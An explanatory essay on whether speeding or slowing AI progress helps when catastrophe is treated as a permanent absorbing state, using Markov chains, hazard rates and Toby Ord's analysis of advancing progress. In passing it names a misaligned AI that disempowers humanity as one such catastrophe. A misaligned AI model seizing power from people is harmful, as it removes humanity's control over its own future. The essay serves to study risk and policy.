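# Speeding or slowing AI progress when catastrophe is an absorbing state

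## What does it mean to treat catastrophe as an absorbing state?

People disagree about how fast developers should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and whether anyone should slow them down. Faster progress could bring medical treatments, higher incomes and new science sooner. It could also bring an existential catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define as human extinction or an equally total and permanent loss of human welfare. Some proposals for slowing down now include specific numbers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose, for example at 1 percent a month. Gan also cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that slower gains in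 capability could allow an extra year or two for safety work.

Whether speeding or slowing AI progress helps depends heavily on whether a catastrophe would be permanent. In probability theory, a state that a process can never leave is called an absorbing state, and there is a small set of tools for analyzing processes that can enter one.

### States and the moves between them

A state describes a situation at one moment, including all the information required for a model of what may happen next. In the board game snakes and ladders, the state is the square a player's counter is on. Every square before the last is a transient state, because the counter will eventually leave it. The final square is an absorbing state, because play stops there.

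That game has only one absorbing state, a good one. A model of catastrophe has at least one bad absorbing state, and may also have a good one, such as a secure future in which the danger has permanently passed. Extinction is the obvious bad case, but Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also lists a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes and a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity while keeping the species alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that describing such a condition cannot establish that it would be permanent.

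Two assumptions keep the mathematics simple. The first is the Markov property, under which the next move depends only on the present state:

P(next state | present state and all earlier states) = P(next state | present state)

Snakes and ladders has this property because a counter's chances from square 40 are the same whether it reached that square by a ladder or a snake. Blackjack lacks it if the state is only the cards now on the table, since the cards dealt earlier affect what remains in the deck.

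The second assumption, stationarity, is that the rate of moving from state i to state j is the same at every date, q_ij(t) = q_ij. If the players of a board game swapped their fair die for a loaded one at noon, the game would still have the Markov property but would no longer be stationary. AI development may violate both assumptions, for instance if safety research done during a long wait makes a later system less dangerous.

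### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

The hazard rate, written h, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. For a light bulb in its fifth year, it is the failure rate among bulbs that have already lasted four years.

Over a very short interval dt, the chance of surviving is 1 − h·dt. The chance of surviving a long period is the product of all these short-interval chances, and multiplying many factors slightly below one gives an exponential. If S(t) is the probability of surviving to date t, then

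S(t) = e^(−X(t)), where X(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds

X(t) is the area under the curve of hazard over time, up to date t. Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the entire curve, extending infinitely into the future, and the probability of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−X).

In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months totals 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe at some point in those months is 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11 percent. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one. In Gan's scenario of unrestrained AI development, which follows the AI Futures Project's judgments and is not an estimate, the hazard climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months. A hazard of 1.20 held for a month would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. The total over the 18 months is about 1.386, which corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. The chance of surviving the whole period depends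 only on the total hazard, not on when the danger comes.

Now suppose the hazard never changes. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is about 90 percent after 100 years and 37 percent after 1,000. The cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. This happens with any constant hazard above zero, though it takes longer with a lower one. If a single company continuously imposed a risk of 1 percent a month, the AI Futures Project's example cap, the chance of surviving ten years would be 30 percent, so such a cap can suit a short dangerous period but not a permanent arrangement.

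Even a falling hazard may not be enough. The table compares three paths that all start at 0.1 percent a year, with figures calculated from the survival formula.

| Path of the hazard | Survival to 100 years | To 1,000 years | To 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls to a half after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
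| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The second and third paths look alike for the first hundred years. On the second, the hazard shrinks so slowly that its sum still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, even if it is extremely remote. On the third, the sum levels off at about 0.14. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state more generally that long-run survival is possible if and only if cumulative risk is finite, which roughly requires a world that keeps getting safer.

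Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-made catastrophes. A civilisation that avoided all of those would still not survive for ever, because a natural catastrophe would eventually end it. They cite an estimate, based on the record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals, that the chance of a natural catastrophe is below one in 870,000 a year. At that upper bound, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 99 percent, so natural risk hardly affects comparisons over shorter periods.

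### Why irreversibility changes a decision

A shop takes in 100 a day and has a 1 percent chance each day of a mishap. If a mishap costs only that day's takings, the shop averages 99 a day and expects 990,000 over 10,000 days. If a mishap closes the shop for good, the expected total is 9,900, however long the lease. The probability of a mishap and the immediate loss are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the trading days lost after the shop closes.

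An insurer covering thousands of shops can average out such closures because the surviving shops' premiums pay for the losses. Humanity is in the position of a single shop, which can't average out its own closure. After an absorbing loss, there are no later rounds in which to win it back.

In these models, u is the flow value, the value enjoyed per year in a given state, and V is the continuation value, the expected value of everything from now on, given survival to now. A setback that passes reduces u for a while. An absorbing catastrophe with zero value eliminates all of V, so a hazard h carries an expected loss of h × V per year. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that raising the chance of surviving a near-term danger from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the entire future by 81/80, or 1.0125, so the one percentage point is worth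 more the longer and better that future is.

Irreversibility raises the stakes of both speeding up and slowing down, so it is not in itself an argument for going slowly. A large V increases the expected loss from each year of exposure to danger, but delay adds years of exposure if progress leads out of the danger. Which pace is better depends on how a change of pace affects the hazard.

### An example with two endings

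A small chain with invented numbers illustrates the competing effects. It has two transient states, "today" and "advanced AI", and two absorbing states, "secure future" and "catastrophe". The world moves from today to advanced AI at a rate of 0.10 a year and to catastrophe at 0.01. From advanced AI, it moves to the secure future at 0.04 and to catastrophe at 0.01. Life has a flow value of 1 a year today and 2 a year with advanced AI. The secure future is worth a lump sum W, and catastrophe is worth 0.

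When a state has several possible exits, the average time spent in it is one divided by the sum of the exit rates, and the probability that a given exit happens first is its rate divided by that sum. In the chain, the "today" state lasts an average of 1/0.11 years, or about 9.1, and leads to advanced AI with probability 10/11. The "advanced AI" state lasts an average of 20 years and leads to the secure future with probability 4/5.

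Three quantities follow, and a change of pace can move each of them separately.

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − (10/11 × 4/5) = 3/11, or about 27 percent. This is equivalent to a cumulative risk of about 0.32, which is finite only because the chain contains a state where the hazard is zero.

The expected value accrued before reaching either absorbing state is about 45.5, from 9.1 years at a value of 1 per year plus a 10/11 chance of 20 years at a value of 2 per year.

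The date at which the good outcome begins is on average 29 years away, in the runs that reach it.

The first two combine to give the continuation value, V = 45.5 + 0.73W. The date when W arrives does not affect V here because W is the same lump sum whenever it arrives. The date would matter if later benefits counted for less, or if an outside event, such as the death of the sun, fixed when the good future ends.

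### What "faster" can mean

Ord represents history as a curve v(t) of value per year and distinguishes two ways of speeding it up. An advancement shifts the whole curve earlier by a fixed time d, so that v*(t) = v(t + d). With an advancement of one year, the world of 2040 arrives in 2039 and the world of 2100 in 2099. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes this as moving civilisation's internal clock forward, with a temporary burst of faster progress producing a lasting head start. Ord thinks even a one-year advancement would be very hard to achieve, perhaps taking about as much effort as everyone alive working for a year. The reverse of an advancement is a delay. In the example chain, the crudest way to model an advancement is to start in the advanced AI state instead of the today state.

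A speed-up compresses the curve, so that v*(t) = v(g·t) with g above 1. If g is 1.01, the lead keeps growing: the world achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Ord warns that many apparent speed-ups are only advancements. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so a people who adopted it early probably brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Similarly, an AI laboratory may only bring forward a discovery that a rival would have made a few months later.

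Under both definitions, everything speeds up or slows down together. In the chain, a general speed-up multiplies all four rates by the same factor, including the two that lead to catastrophe. A speed-up of AI alone might instead raise only the rate at which advanced AI arrives, which is 0.10, and leave the other three unchanged. Advanced AI would then arrive sooner, while laws, institutions and defences developed no faster than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a parallel from biology, where supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research would.

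Most proposals for slowing AI are selective in this way, and their effects depend on the details. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all of a company's computing power goes to serving customers from one in which the power freed from capability research goes to safety research. Both delay capabilities by the same number of months, but the second builds up more protection. A result about uniform changes of pace therefore isn't enough to decide whether either pause is worthwhile.

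A permanent halt differs from a pause of any length because it removes the way out of the dangerous period instead of only delaying it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if all technology stood still, the hazard would stay constant and above zero, making long-run survival impossible. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough replays of the century, one would presumably end in disaster. This conclusion does not apply to a halt in AI alone if other kinds of progress keep reducing the danger.

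In the example chain, a halt sets the rate of 0.10 to zero. If today's hazard of 0.01 persists, catastrophe is certain and comes after 100 years on average. The value accrued before then is 100, and the secure future never begins. Continuing is worth 45.5 + 0.73W, so halting is better only if W is below 75, which is less than 38 years of life at the flow value of advanced AI. But if most of today's hazard came from AI development itself, so that stopping cut it to 0.001, catastrophe would still be certain but would come after 1,000 years on average, and the threshold would rise to about 1,310.

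## If everything speeds up equally, does the chance of catastrophe change?

A uniform speed-up or slowdown doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. Multiplying every rate in a continuous-time Markov chain by the same factor changes how soon the process reaches an absorbing state, but not the probability of ending in each one. Anyone who argues that a faster pace is safer or more dangerous therefore has to identify something that doesn't speed up in proportion to the rest.

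### Why the odds stay the same

The exit rates of a state determine both how long the process stays there on average and how likely it is to take each exit. Each exit can be pictured as having an alarm clock, and the process takes the exit whose clock rings first. Norris's textbook *Markov Chains* (1997) gives an example with rates of 2 and 4. The average wait for the first ring is one-sixth of a unit of time, and the process takes the exit with rate 2 one time in three. Doubling both rates halves the average wait to one-twelfth but leaves the chance of taking that exit at one-third, because 4/(4 + 8) = 2/(2 + 4).

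In general, let q_i be the sum of all the exit rates q_ij from state i. If every rate rises by a factor c, then

P(next state is j) = c·q_ij / (c·q_i) = q_ij / q_i

average stay in i = 1 / (c·q_i)

The factor cancels from the odds and remains in the length of stay.

The same reasoning extends from one exit to a whole history. The states that the process visits, listed in order without dates, form a Markov chain called the embedded jump chain. Whitt (2014), in *Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, shows that one can build any continuous-time chain with finitely many states by taking a chain that moves in steps and giving each step a random duration. In his example, Winnie-the-Pooh wanders among three honey trees. Fixed odds determine which tree comes next, and he stays an average of five hours at two of the trees and four hours at the third. If every stay were half as long, any given sequence of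 trees would be just as likely as before.

Whether the process ever reaches catastrophe depends only on this list. The chance of catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that end there, and a uniform speed-up doesn't change any of those probabilities.

Speeding everything up equally would leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged even if the world could fall back from advanced technology to an earlier stage and recover, any number of times. The lecture notes *Section 19 Class structure and hitting times* work through a chain that can move back and forth between two states before a third absorbs it. From the second state, the chance of ever returning to the first is one-third, and the average time from the first state to absorption is 5/4. Doubling all the rates would halve the time to 5/8, but the chance would still be one-third.

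Catastrophe can also be a group of states that the process can move around in but never leave. Norris defines absorption probabilities for any such group, called a closed class, and *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) uses the same definition. A permanent global dictatorship with a succession of rulers would be one example. A uniform speed-up would shorten each reign without changing the chance that the dictatorship arises.

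### The same proof with matrices

Adding up routes one at a time is tedious in a large chain, and impossible by hand if routes can loop. Matrices do it in one step. Let T hold the jump chain's probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and let R hold its probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The fundamental matrix, N, is

N = I + T + T² + T³ + … = (I − T)⁻¹

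where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each power T^k contains the probabilities of being in each transient state after k moves, so the sum gives the average number of visits to each state before absorption. As the teaching notes *Absorbing Markov Chains* and *Input-Output Analysis* (2023) both set out, the absorption probabilities are then the entries of the product NR. In words, this multiplies the average number of visits to each state by the chance that a visit ends in catastrophe, and adds the results. No rate or duration appears anywhere in the calculation.

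In the example chain, the world visits the "today" state once and the "advanced AI" state 10/11 times on average. A visit to "today" leads directly to catastrophe with probability 1/11, and a visit to "advanced AI" does so with probability 1/5. This gives the same chance of catastrophe as before:

P(catastrophe) = (1 × 1/11) + (10/11 × 1/5) = 3/11 = 27.3%

The same visit counts also give the expected years in each state. Milliken (2019), in *Applications of the fundamental matrix to mean absorption and conditional mean absorption*, proves that the average time to absorption in a continuous-time chain follows from the fundamental matrix of its jump chain. In the example, the expected time is 9.1 years in today's state and 18.2 years (10/11 of a 20-year visit) with advanced AI.

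Norris gives a version that uses the rates directly. Let h_i be the chance of ever reaching catastrophe from state i, and k_i the average time from i to either absorbing state. Using the convention that q_ii = −q_i, every transient state satisfies

Σ_j q_ij·h_j = 0 and −Σ_j q_ij·k_j = 1

Multiplying all the rates by c doesn't change the solution for h, because the right-hand side of its equation is zero. From the advanced AI state, for instance, the equation is 0.01 − 0.05h = 0, and doubling the rates makes it 0.02 − 0.10h = 0. Both give h = 0.2. The right-hand side of the equation for k is one, so k is divided by c.

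### What a faster pace costs in the example

The table shows the example chain at half speed, at its original speed and at double speed.

| | All rates halved | Original rates | All rates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Chance of a secure future | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Expected years in today's state | 18.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Expected years with advanced AI | 36.4 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
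| Value accrued before absorption | 90.9 | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| Average wait for the secure future, if it comes | 58.2 years | 29.1 years | 14.5 years |

Doubling the pace does not reduce the chance of catastrophe and loses 22.7 units of value, so without discounting the faster path is worse. The loss is the same whatever the value of the secure future, W, but it is a smaller percentage of the total when W is larger. If W is 100, the continuation value falls from 118.2 to 95.5, a loss of 19 percent. If W is a million, the loss is about 0.003 percent. People who expect the secure future to be enormously valuable can therefore reasonably treat a uniform change of pace as close to neutral.

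The ranking also assumes that the years before absorption have positive value. If the flow values were zero, the pace would make no difference, and if they were negative, faster would be better.

Continuation value at speed c is 45.5/c + 0.73W, which rises without limit as c approaches zero. Taken literally, the model implies that slower is always better, because slowing down also slows the two hazards and the world gets more good years for the same total risk. The halt considered earlier, by contrast, stopped only the arrival of advanced AI and left today's hazard unchanged. It is hard to think of a real policy that would slow every danger in proportion.

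The chance of catastrophe also stays the same if each state speeds up by a different factor. *Law of large numbers for the SIR epidemic on a random graph* (2013), a study of how disease spreads through a network, includes a proof for a clock whose speed depends on the current state. Such a clock divides all the exit rates of state i by the same number, f(i), so the probability of taking each exit doesn't change. In the example chain, doubling the exit rates of either transient state alone leaves the chance of catastrophe at 27.3 percent. Doing this to today's state loses 4.5 units of value, while doing it to the advanced AI state loses 18.2, because people spend longer there and each year is worth twice as much.

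The result holds even if the rates are unknown. Someone might think a safe version of the chain and a dangerous one are equally likely. A uniform speed-up leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged in each version, so it also leaves the average of the two unchanged.

### A pace that changes over time

Technological progress does not run at a constant speed, but the result survives booms and slumps if they affect every rate alike. Albrecher and Bladt (2018), in *Inhomogeneous phase-type distributions and heavy tails*, studied chains of this kind as a way of modelling insurance claims. At date t, every rate is its usual value multiplied by a common pace, λ(t). One can then define an internal clock that adds up the pace so far:

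Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

If the pace is normal for ten years, triple for the next five and half for the ten after that, the internal clock shows 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 years when the calendar shows 25. Albrecher and Bladt prove that the chance of having avoided absorption by date t equals the chance of having avoided it by internal time Λ(t) in the chain with constant rates. Their model has only one absorbing state, but the result extends directly to two because λ(t) cancels from the odds of where each exit leads, whatever its date. Changing the speed of everything equally therefore changes when the process ends, but not the probability that it ends in catastrophe.

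Statisticians use this separation between a chain's structure and its pace. *Parameter Estimation for Time-Scaled Inhomogeneous Phase-Type Distributions from Discrete Observations* (2025) represents the structure by one fixed matrix and the pace by a single function of time that multiplies the matrix.

The chance of catastrophe stays the same only if the internal clock keeps running without limit. If the pace starts at its normal level and falls continuously at a rate of 5 percent a year, the internal clock never passes 20 years. In the example chain, the probability of catastrophe is then 15.7 percent and that of the secure future is 30.4 percent. In the remaining 53.9 percent of cases, the world stays in one of the transient states forever, because progress and danger both die away.

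The eventual chance of catastrophe returns to the original 27.3 percent if λ(t) declines more slowly, as in one of Albrecher and Bladt's cases, where λ(t) = 1/(1 + t). Λ(t) is then the natural logarithm of 1 + t, which grows without limit, although with t in years the internal clock would take about 485 million years to reach 20.

### What breaks the result

Speeding everything up equally doesn't change the eventual chance of catastrophe, but it does change the chance of catastrophe by a particular date. After 20 years at the original speed, the example world has a 15.7 percent chance of having suffered catastrophe and a 30.4 percent chance of having reached the secure future. Otherwise, it is still in a transient state. At double speed, the chance of catastrophe is 22.8 percent and the chance of the secure future is 55.4 percent. The 20-year risk rises by nearly half only because doubling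 the speed brings forward risk that the world would have faced anyway, so someone who looked only at those 20 years would wrongly conclude that it makes catastrophe more likely overall.

With an outside deadline, this difference in timing can change the final probability of catastrophe. Suppose an asteroid will strike in year 20 and only a secure civilisation could deflect it. Every run still in a transient state then ends in catastrophe, so doubling the speed lowers the total probability from 69.6 to 44.6 percent. If instead a perfect safeguard becomes available in year 20 to everyone still alive, however fast they have been moving, doubling the speed raises the probability from 15.7 to 22.8 percent.

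If the secure future is worth w a year until some remote fixed date, instead of a lump sum, reaching it sooner makes it worth more, even though the chance of reaching it stays the same. Doubling all the rates makes it start 14.5 years earlier in the 72.7 percent of runs that reach it, which adds an expected 10.6w. That exceeds the 22.7 units lost beforehand if w is above about 2.15. Life with advanced AI is worth 2 a year, so life in the secure future would have to be only slightly better for the faster path to have the higher expected value.

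The result also fails if some hazard doesn't speed up or slow down with the rest of the process. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ismam turned Ord's estimates of existential risk into a continuous-time chain with eleven causes of catastrophe, each an absorbing state. The rate for supervolcanoes is constant, the rate for climate change doubles every ten years and the rate for unaligned AI doubles every five. Ismam chose these paths only as a demonstration, but they show how timing affects the odds when hazards don't all change at the same pace. Considered alone, nuclear war and climate change each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Allowing for the chance that another catastrophe happens first lowers this to about 0.095 percent for nuclear war and 0.088 percent for climate change. The climate risk falls by more because most of it comes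 late in the century, when another catastrophe is more likely to have already happened.

Faster AI development would not change how often supervolcanoes erupt, so the world would face less volcanic risk before reaching any given level of technology. Whether total risk fell would depend on how much of the danger builds up with time and how much comes from the new technology.

Skipping a state also changes the chance of catastrophe, because it removes the possibility of moving from that state to catastrophe. A uniform speed-up leaves that transition possible and only shortens the time spent in the state.

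## Does jumping ahead lose the value of the years skipped?

If all progress came a year sooner, the world would skip one year of life at today's level. If humanity's end date stayed fixed, the world would gain an extra year at the final level in return, which could be much higher than today's. If the end also came a year sooner, nothing would replace the skipped year.

Toby Ord makes this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, which Forethought published in 2024. He is responding to a common economic case for progress, which holds that quality of life has tended to rise, so a lasting head start should make almost every later year better than it would have been. Ord describes himself as an advocate for progress and doesn't claim that advancing it is bad. He argues that historical evidence of improving lives can't settle whether advancing progress is good, because that evidence has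 no bearing on whether progress also brings humanity's end closer.

### The shifted curve

Suppose humanity has n years left, and v(t) is the value per year at date t. The total value of the future, V, is the area under this curve from 0 to n. An advancement of d years replaces v(t) with v(t + d). If the end date stays fixed, the new total is

V* = ∫₀ⁿ v(t + d) dt

Writing s for t + d turns this into the area under the original curve from d to n + d. Compared with V, it lacks the first d years and has d extra years at the end:

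V* − V = (area from n to n + d) − (area from 0 to d)

If the end moves forward as well, the integral stops at n − d, when the world has reached the point on the curve where it would originally have ended. The extra years disappear, leaving only the loss:

V* − V = −(area from 0 to d)

The table works through a curve that starts at 100 in the first year and rises by 1 each year for a century.

| | Original path | One year ahead, end date fixed | One year ahead, end moves too |
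|---|---|---|---|
| Value of year 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Value of year 99 | 198 | 199 | 199 |
| Value of year 100 | 199 | 200 | 0 |
| Years lived | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Total value | 14,950 | 15,050 | 14,850 |

In the last column, each of the first 99 years is better by 1, which adds 99. Year 100, which would have been worth 199, never happens. The net loss is 100, the value of the first year on the original path. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

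The proof doesn't require a rising curve. The loss would be the same if value in the later years stayed flat or fluctuated, provided the whole curve moved together. The average value of the years people live rises slightly, from 149.5 to 150, because the skipped year was the worst one. But Ord's comparison covers the whole period up to the original end date, and over that period both the total and the average fall.

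### Outside and inside endings

Economists call a fixed end date exogenous and one that moves with progress endogenous. Ord's examples of exogenous endings are the sun burning out, a supervolcanic eruption and an asteroid impact. His endogenous endings include nuclear war, running out of resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. The simplest endogenous case is a technology that inevitably causes extinction soon after its discovery. A permanent totalitarian regime would leave people alive, so the relevant date is when the regime begins.

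Progress might postpone some endings with outside causes, for instance by providing a defence against asteroids sooner. Ord accepts this possibility but thinks there is little natural risk to remove, while progress appears to add larger human-made risks. The argument for progress would also be a different one, based on a longer future instead of a better one.

Models with an infinite future hide the loss. If the curve in the table kept rising by 1 a year for ever, a one-year advancement would make every year better. But if the curve ends at a date that progress brings forward, the total falls by 100, whether that date is a century or a million years away. A more distant end gives the improvements longer to add up, but it also makes the lost final year more valuable by the same amount. The infinite case reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme, in which each year's benefit comes from the year after and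 the debt never falls due. Discounting future value can also hide the loss, because it gives a distant final year very little weight.

### How an advancement compares with other changes

Ord classifies lasting changes to humanity's path into four idealised types: advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements. A gain adds a fixed amount to the value of every year, while an enhancement multiplies every year's value by the same factor. Saving a species from extinction would be a gain if the species' value is proportional to how long it survives. Improving humanity's values shortly before they become permanent could be an enhancement.

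The table gives his formulas for small changes and their results for the century-long curve above. Here v_now, v_end and v_avg are the present, final and average values per year.

| Change | New curve | Effect on total value | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end fixed | v(t + d) | (v_end − v_now) × d | +100 for one year |
| Advancement, end moves | v(t + d) | −v_now × d | −100 for one year |
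| Speed-up, end fixed | v(g·t) | (v_end − v_avg) × (1 − 1/g) × n | +50 for 1% |
| Speed-up, end moves | v(g·t) | −v_avg × (1 − 1/g) × n | −148 for 1% |
| Gain | v(t) + a | a × n | +100 for 1 unit a year |
| Enhancement | k·v(t) | (k − 1) × v_avg × n | +150 for 1% |

The length of the future, n, appears in every formula except those for an advancement. If quality of life eventually levels off, a one-year advancement is worth the same whether humanity then lasts a million years or a billion, but reducing the risk of early extinction becomes more valuable the longer the potential future is. Ord estimates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, bringing progress forward by one year would matter about as much as raising the chance of surviving near-term dangers by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, even though the comparison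 favours the advancement by assuming a fixed end date.

A head start may also wear off before humanity ends. Ord finds that its value is then its length multiplied by the difference between the yearly value when it wears off and the yearly value now. In the example, a one-year lead that wears off when the curve reaches 180 adds about 80, because the world spends an extra year near 180 while the original path catches up, instead of a year at today's level. The head start's value no longer depends on whether the end comes from outside or inside. It would be greatest if the head start wore off at the peak of the curve.

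### When nobody knows which ending to expect

Let p be the chance that the end is fixed from outside. A one-year advancement always loses a year at today's level and has a chance p of gaining a year at the final level, so it has a positive expected value if

p × v_end > v_now

Ord gives the example, in a footnote to the Forethought essay, that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, an advancement is worthwhile when the chance of an outside ending is above 10 percent. He considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. In the century-long example, the final year is only twice as good as the first, so the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

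One published reply, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues that worlds with outside endings probably contain most of the value. A civilisation that lasts until something external destroys it has probably spread more widely, governed itself more wisely and survived longer than one that destroys itself. If the two kinds of ending are equally likely, it is better to plan for the more valuable worlds, where faster progress helps. But the reply also notes that if inside endings are 15 times as likely and worlds with outside endings are only 10 times as valuable, most of the expected value lies in worlds where slowing down is better.

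In a world with an inside ending, a one-year advancement loses one year at today's level, however valuable the rest of that world's future is. In a world with an outside ending, it gains one year at the final level, however long that world lasts. Comparing the total value of the two kinds of world therefore isn't quite the right test. If inside endings are 15 times as likely, then p is 1/16, and an advancement is worthwhile if the final year before an outside ending would be more than 16 times as good as a year now. Spreading through space could make the final year that good on views that value larger populations, but a longer future alone could not unless value per year kept rising. According to the reply, speeding up might also make an inside ending more likely, which would lower p.

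It also notes that technology may have been harmful overall if animals matter morally, because of factory farming. If that harm outweighs the good in human lives today, the present year has negative value, and skipping it would be a gain even if the end also came sooner.

In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a short discussion on a progress studies forum, one commenter objects that Ord doesn't discount the future. Ord anticipates this in his essay and replies that, with discounting, the case for progress would rest on impatience, since we would get good things sooner but fewer of them overall. Another answer cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that economic growth may shorten the time humanity spends in danger. This challenges Ord's simplest model more seriously, because in that model progress changes when humanity ends but cannot remove any risk.

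A third defence of progress is that society needs steady growth to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible but points out that it would be a reason to raise growth from 2 percent and might be a reason not to raise it from 5 percent.

### Skipping danger as well as life

When catastrophe is a matter of chance, an advancement can affect the risk in several ways. Ord distinguishes three simple cases in his footnotes, using the chance of surviving to each date, S(t), and the hazard rate, h(t).

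In the first case, survival depends on the calendar, so S(t) doesn't change. This corresponds to an outside ending.

In the second case, the whole survival curve moves earlier, so the chance of surviving to date t becomes S(t + d). The danger of the skipped years remains, but it comes all at once. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, jumping ten years ahead would carry an immediate 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. This case corresponds to an inside ending.

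In the third case, the hazard curve moves earlier, and the world avoids the danger of the years it skips. The chance of surviving to date t becomes S(t + d)/S(d). Dividing by S(d) removes the risk from the first d years, so the same ten-year jump would carry no immediate danger.

Ord also suggests a mixed case, in which the total hazard is the sum of two parts. One part, such as the risk from a supervolcano, has the same timing however fast progress goes, while the other, such as the risk from a newly invented weapon, comes sooner if progress speeds up.

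Under the third assumption, an advancement can be worthwhile even if progress causes all the danger. To see when, consider the continuation value, V(t), given survival to date t. Over a short interval dt, people enjoy u·dt, and then receive the rest of the future if they survive. If r is a discount rate that reduces the weight of later value, then

V(t) = u·dt + (1 − h·dt) × (1 − r·dt) × V(t + dt)

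Multiplying this out, dropping terms that contain dt² and rearranging gives

dV/dt = (h + r)·V − u

Without discounting, r is zero, and this becomes

dV/dt = h·V − u

The first term is positive because survivors have got past some of the danger. The second is negative because they have already used up some of the value. A small jump takes the world from V(t) to V(t + dt) without having to live through the interval, so it removes a slice of danger and a slice of life together. It pays only if

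h·V > u

Dividing by h and u shows that the future must be worth more than 1/h years of life at today's level. That is 1,000 years if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper bound on natural risk of one in 870,000 a year, so a jump whose only benefit was to skip a year of natural danger would need a future worth more than 870,000 such years to justify it. The threshold would be higher if the true risk were lower.

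Suppose the hazard and the flow value never change. Then V = u/h, so h·V equals u and the jump changes nothing. For example, if life is worth 1 a year and the hazard is 1 percent a year, the future is worth 100. Jumping ahead by a year loses 1 unit of value and avoids a 1 percent chance of losing 100, so the two effects cancel. Intuitively, if every year is alike, survivors a year from now have the same prospects as people today.

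A jump is therefore worthwhile only if the future is worth more than today's conditions would be if they lasted until catastrophe. This can be true if life will get better, the danger will fall, or both. If the danger is about to rise while life stays much the same, V is below u/h, and staying longer in the safer present is better.

All this assumes that everything moves forward together. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers a case in which it doesn't. Faster progress in biology could let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner, while AI that might help defend against them develops mostly independently of academic science. Speeding up biology alone would then lengthen the dangerous period before the defence arrived. A more valuable future makes this kind of advancement less attractive, whereas it makes a jump that skips danger more attractive.

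One version of Clancy's model uses risk forecasts from subject experts in a forecasting tournament. In that version, accelerating science is undesirable if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts of yearly extinction risk are 140 times those of participants chosen for their record of accurate short-term predictions. With the lower forecasts, Clancy finds that faster science is undesirable only if the long-run future is valued very highly.

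### Skipping a state in the example chain

The example chain allows a larger jump, from today's state directly to advanced AI. On the original path, the world spends an average of 9.1 years in today's state, worth 1 a year, and then has a 10/11 chance of reaching advanced AI. The value of starting today is therefore

V(today) = 9.1 + 10/11 × V(advanced AI)

Jumping ahead loses the expected value of the skipped years, which is 9.1, but it raises the chance of reaching advanced AI from 10/11 to 1 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 27.3 to 20 percent.

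Jumping ahead lowers the expected value accrued before either absorbing state from 45.5 to 40. This loss of 5.5 is smaller than the 9.1 units skipped because the world is now certain to reach the advanced AI period, which lasts an average of 20 years at 2 units a year. The extra 1/11 chance of those 40 units is worth 3.6.

The two values to compare are

V(today) = 45.5 + 0.727W

V(advanced AI) = 40 + 0.8W

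They are equal when W is 75, so the jump pays only if the secure future is worth more than that.

| Value of the secure future, W | Starting today | Starting with advanced AI | Effect of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5 | 40.0 | −5.5 |
| 50 | 81.8 | 80.0 | −1.8 |
| 75 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 118.2 | 120.0 | +1.8 |
| 1,000 | 772.7 | 840.0 | +67.3 |

The condition h·V > u gives the same answer. Today's hazard is 0.01 and the flow value is 1, so V(today) must exceed 100, which it does when W is above 75. This is also the threshold for preferring continued progress to a halt that leaves today's hazard unchanged. The thresholds match because in both cases the alternative to a better future is worth 100, the value of living in today's conditions until catastrophe.

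The same test gives a higher threshold for leaving the advanced AI state. The hazard there is still 0.01, but life is worth 2 a year, so skipping it is worthwhile only if the continuation value exceeds 200, which requires W to be above 200. If W is 100, it is worth jumping out of today's state but not out of the next one. Skipping time loses more value when living conditions are better, so a case for reaching advanced AI quickly doesn't necessarily justify hurrying through the period that follows.

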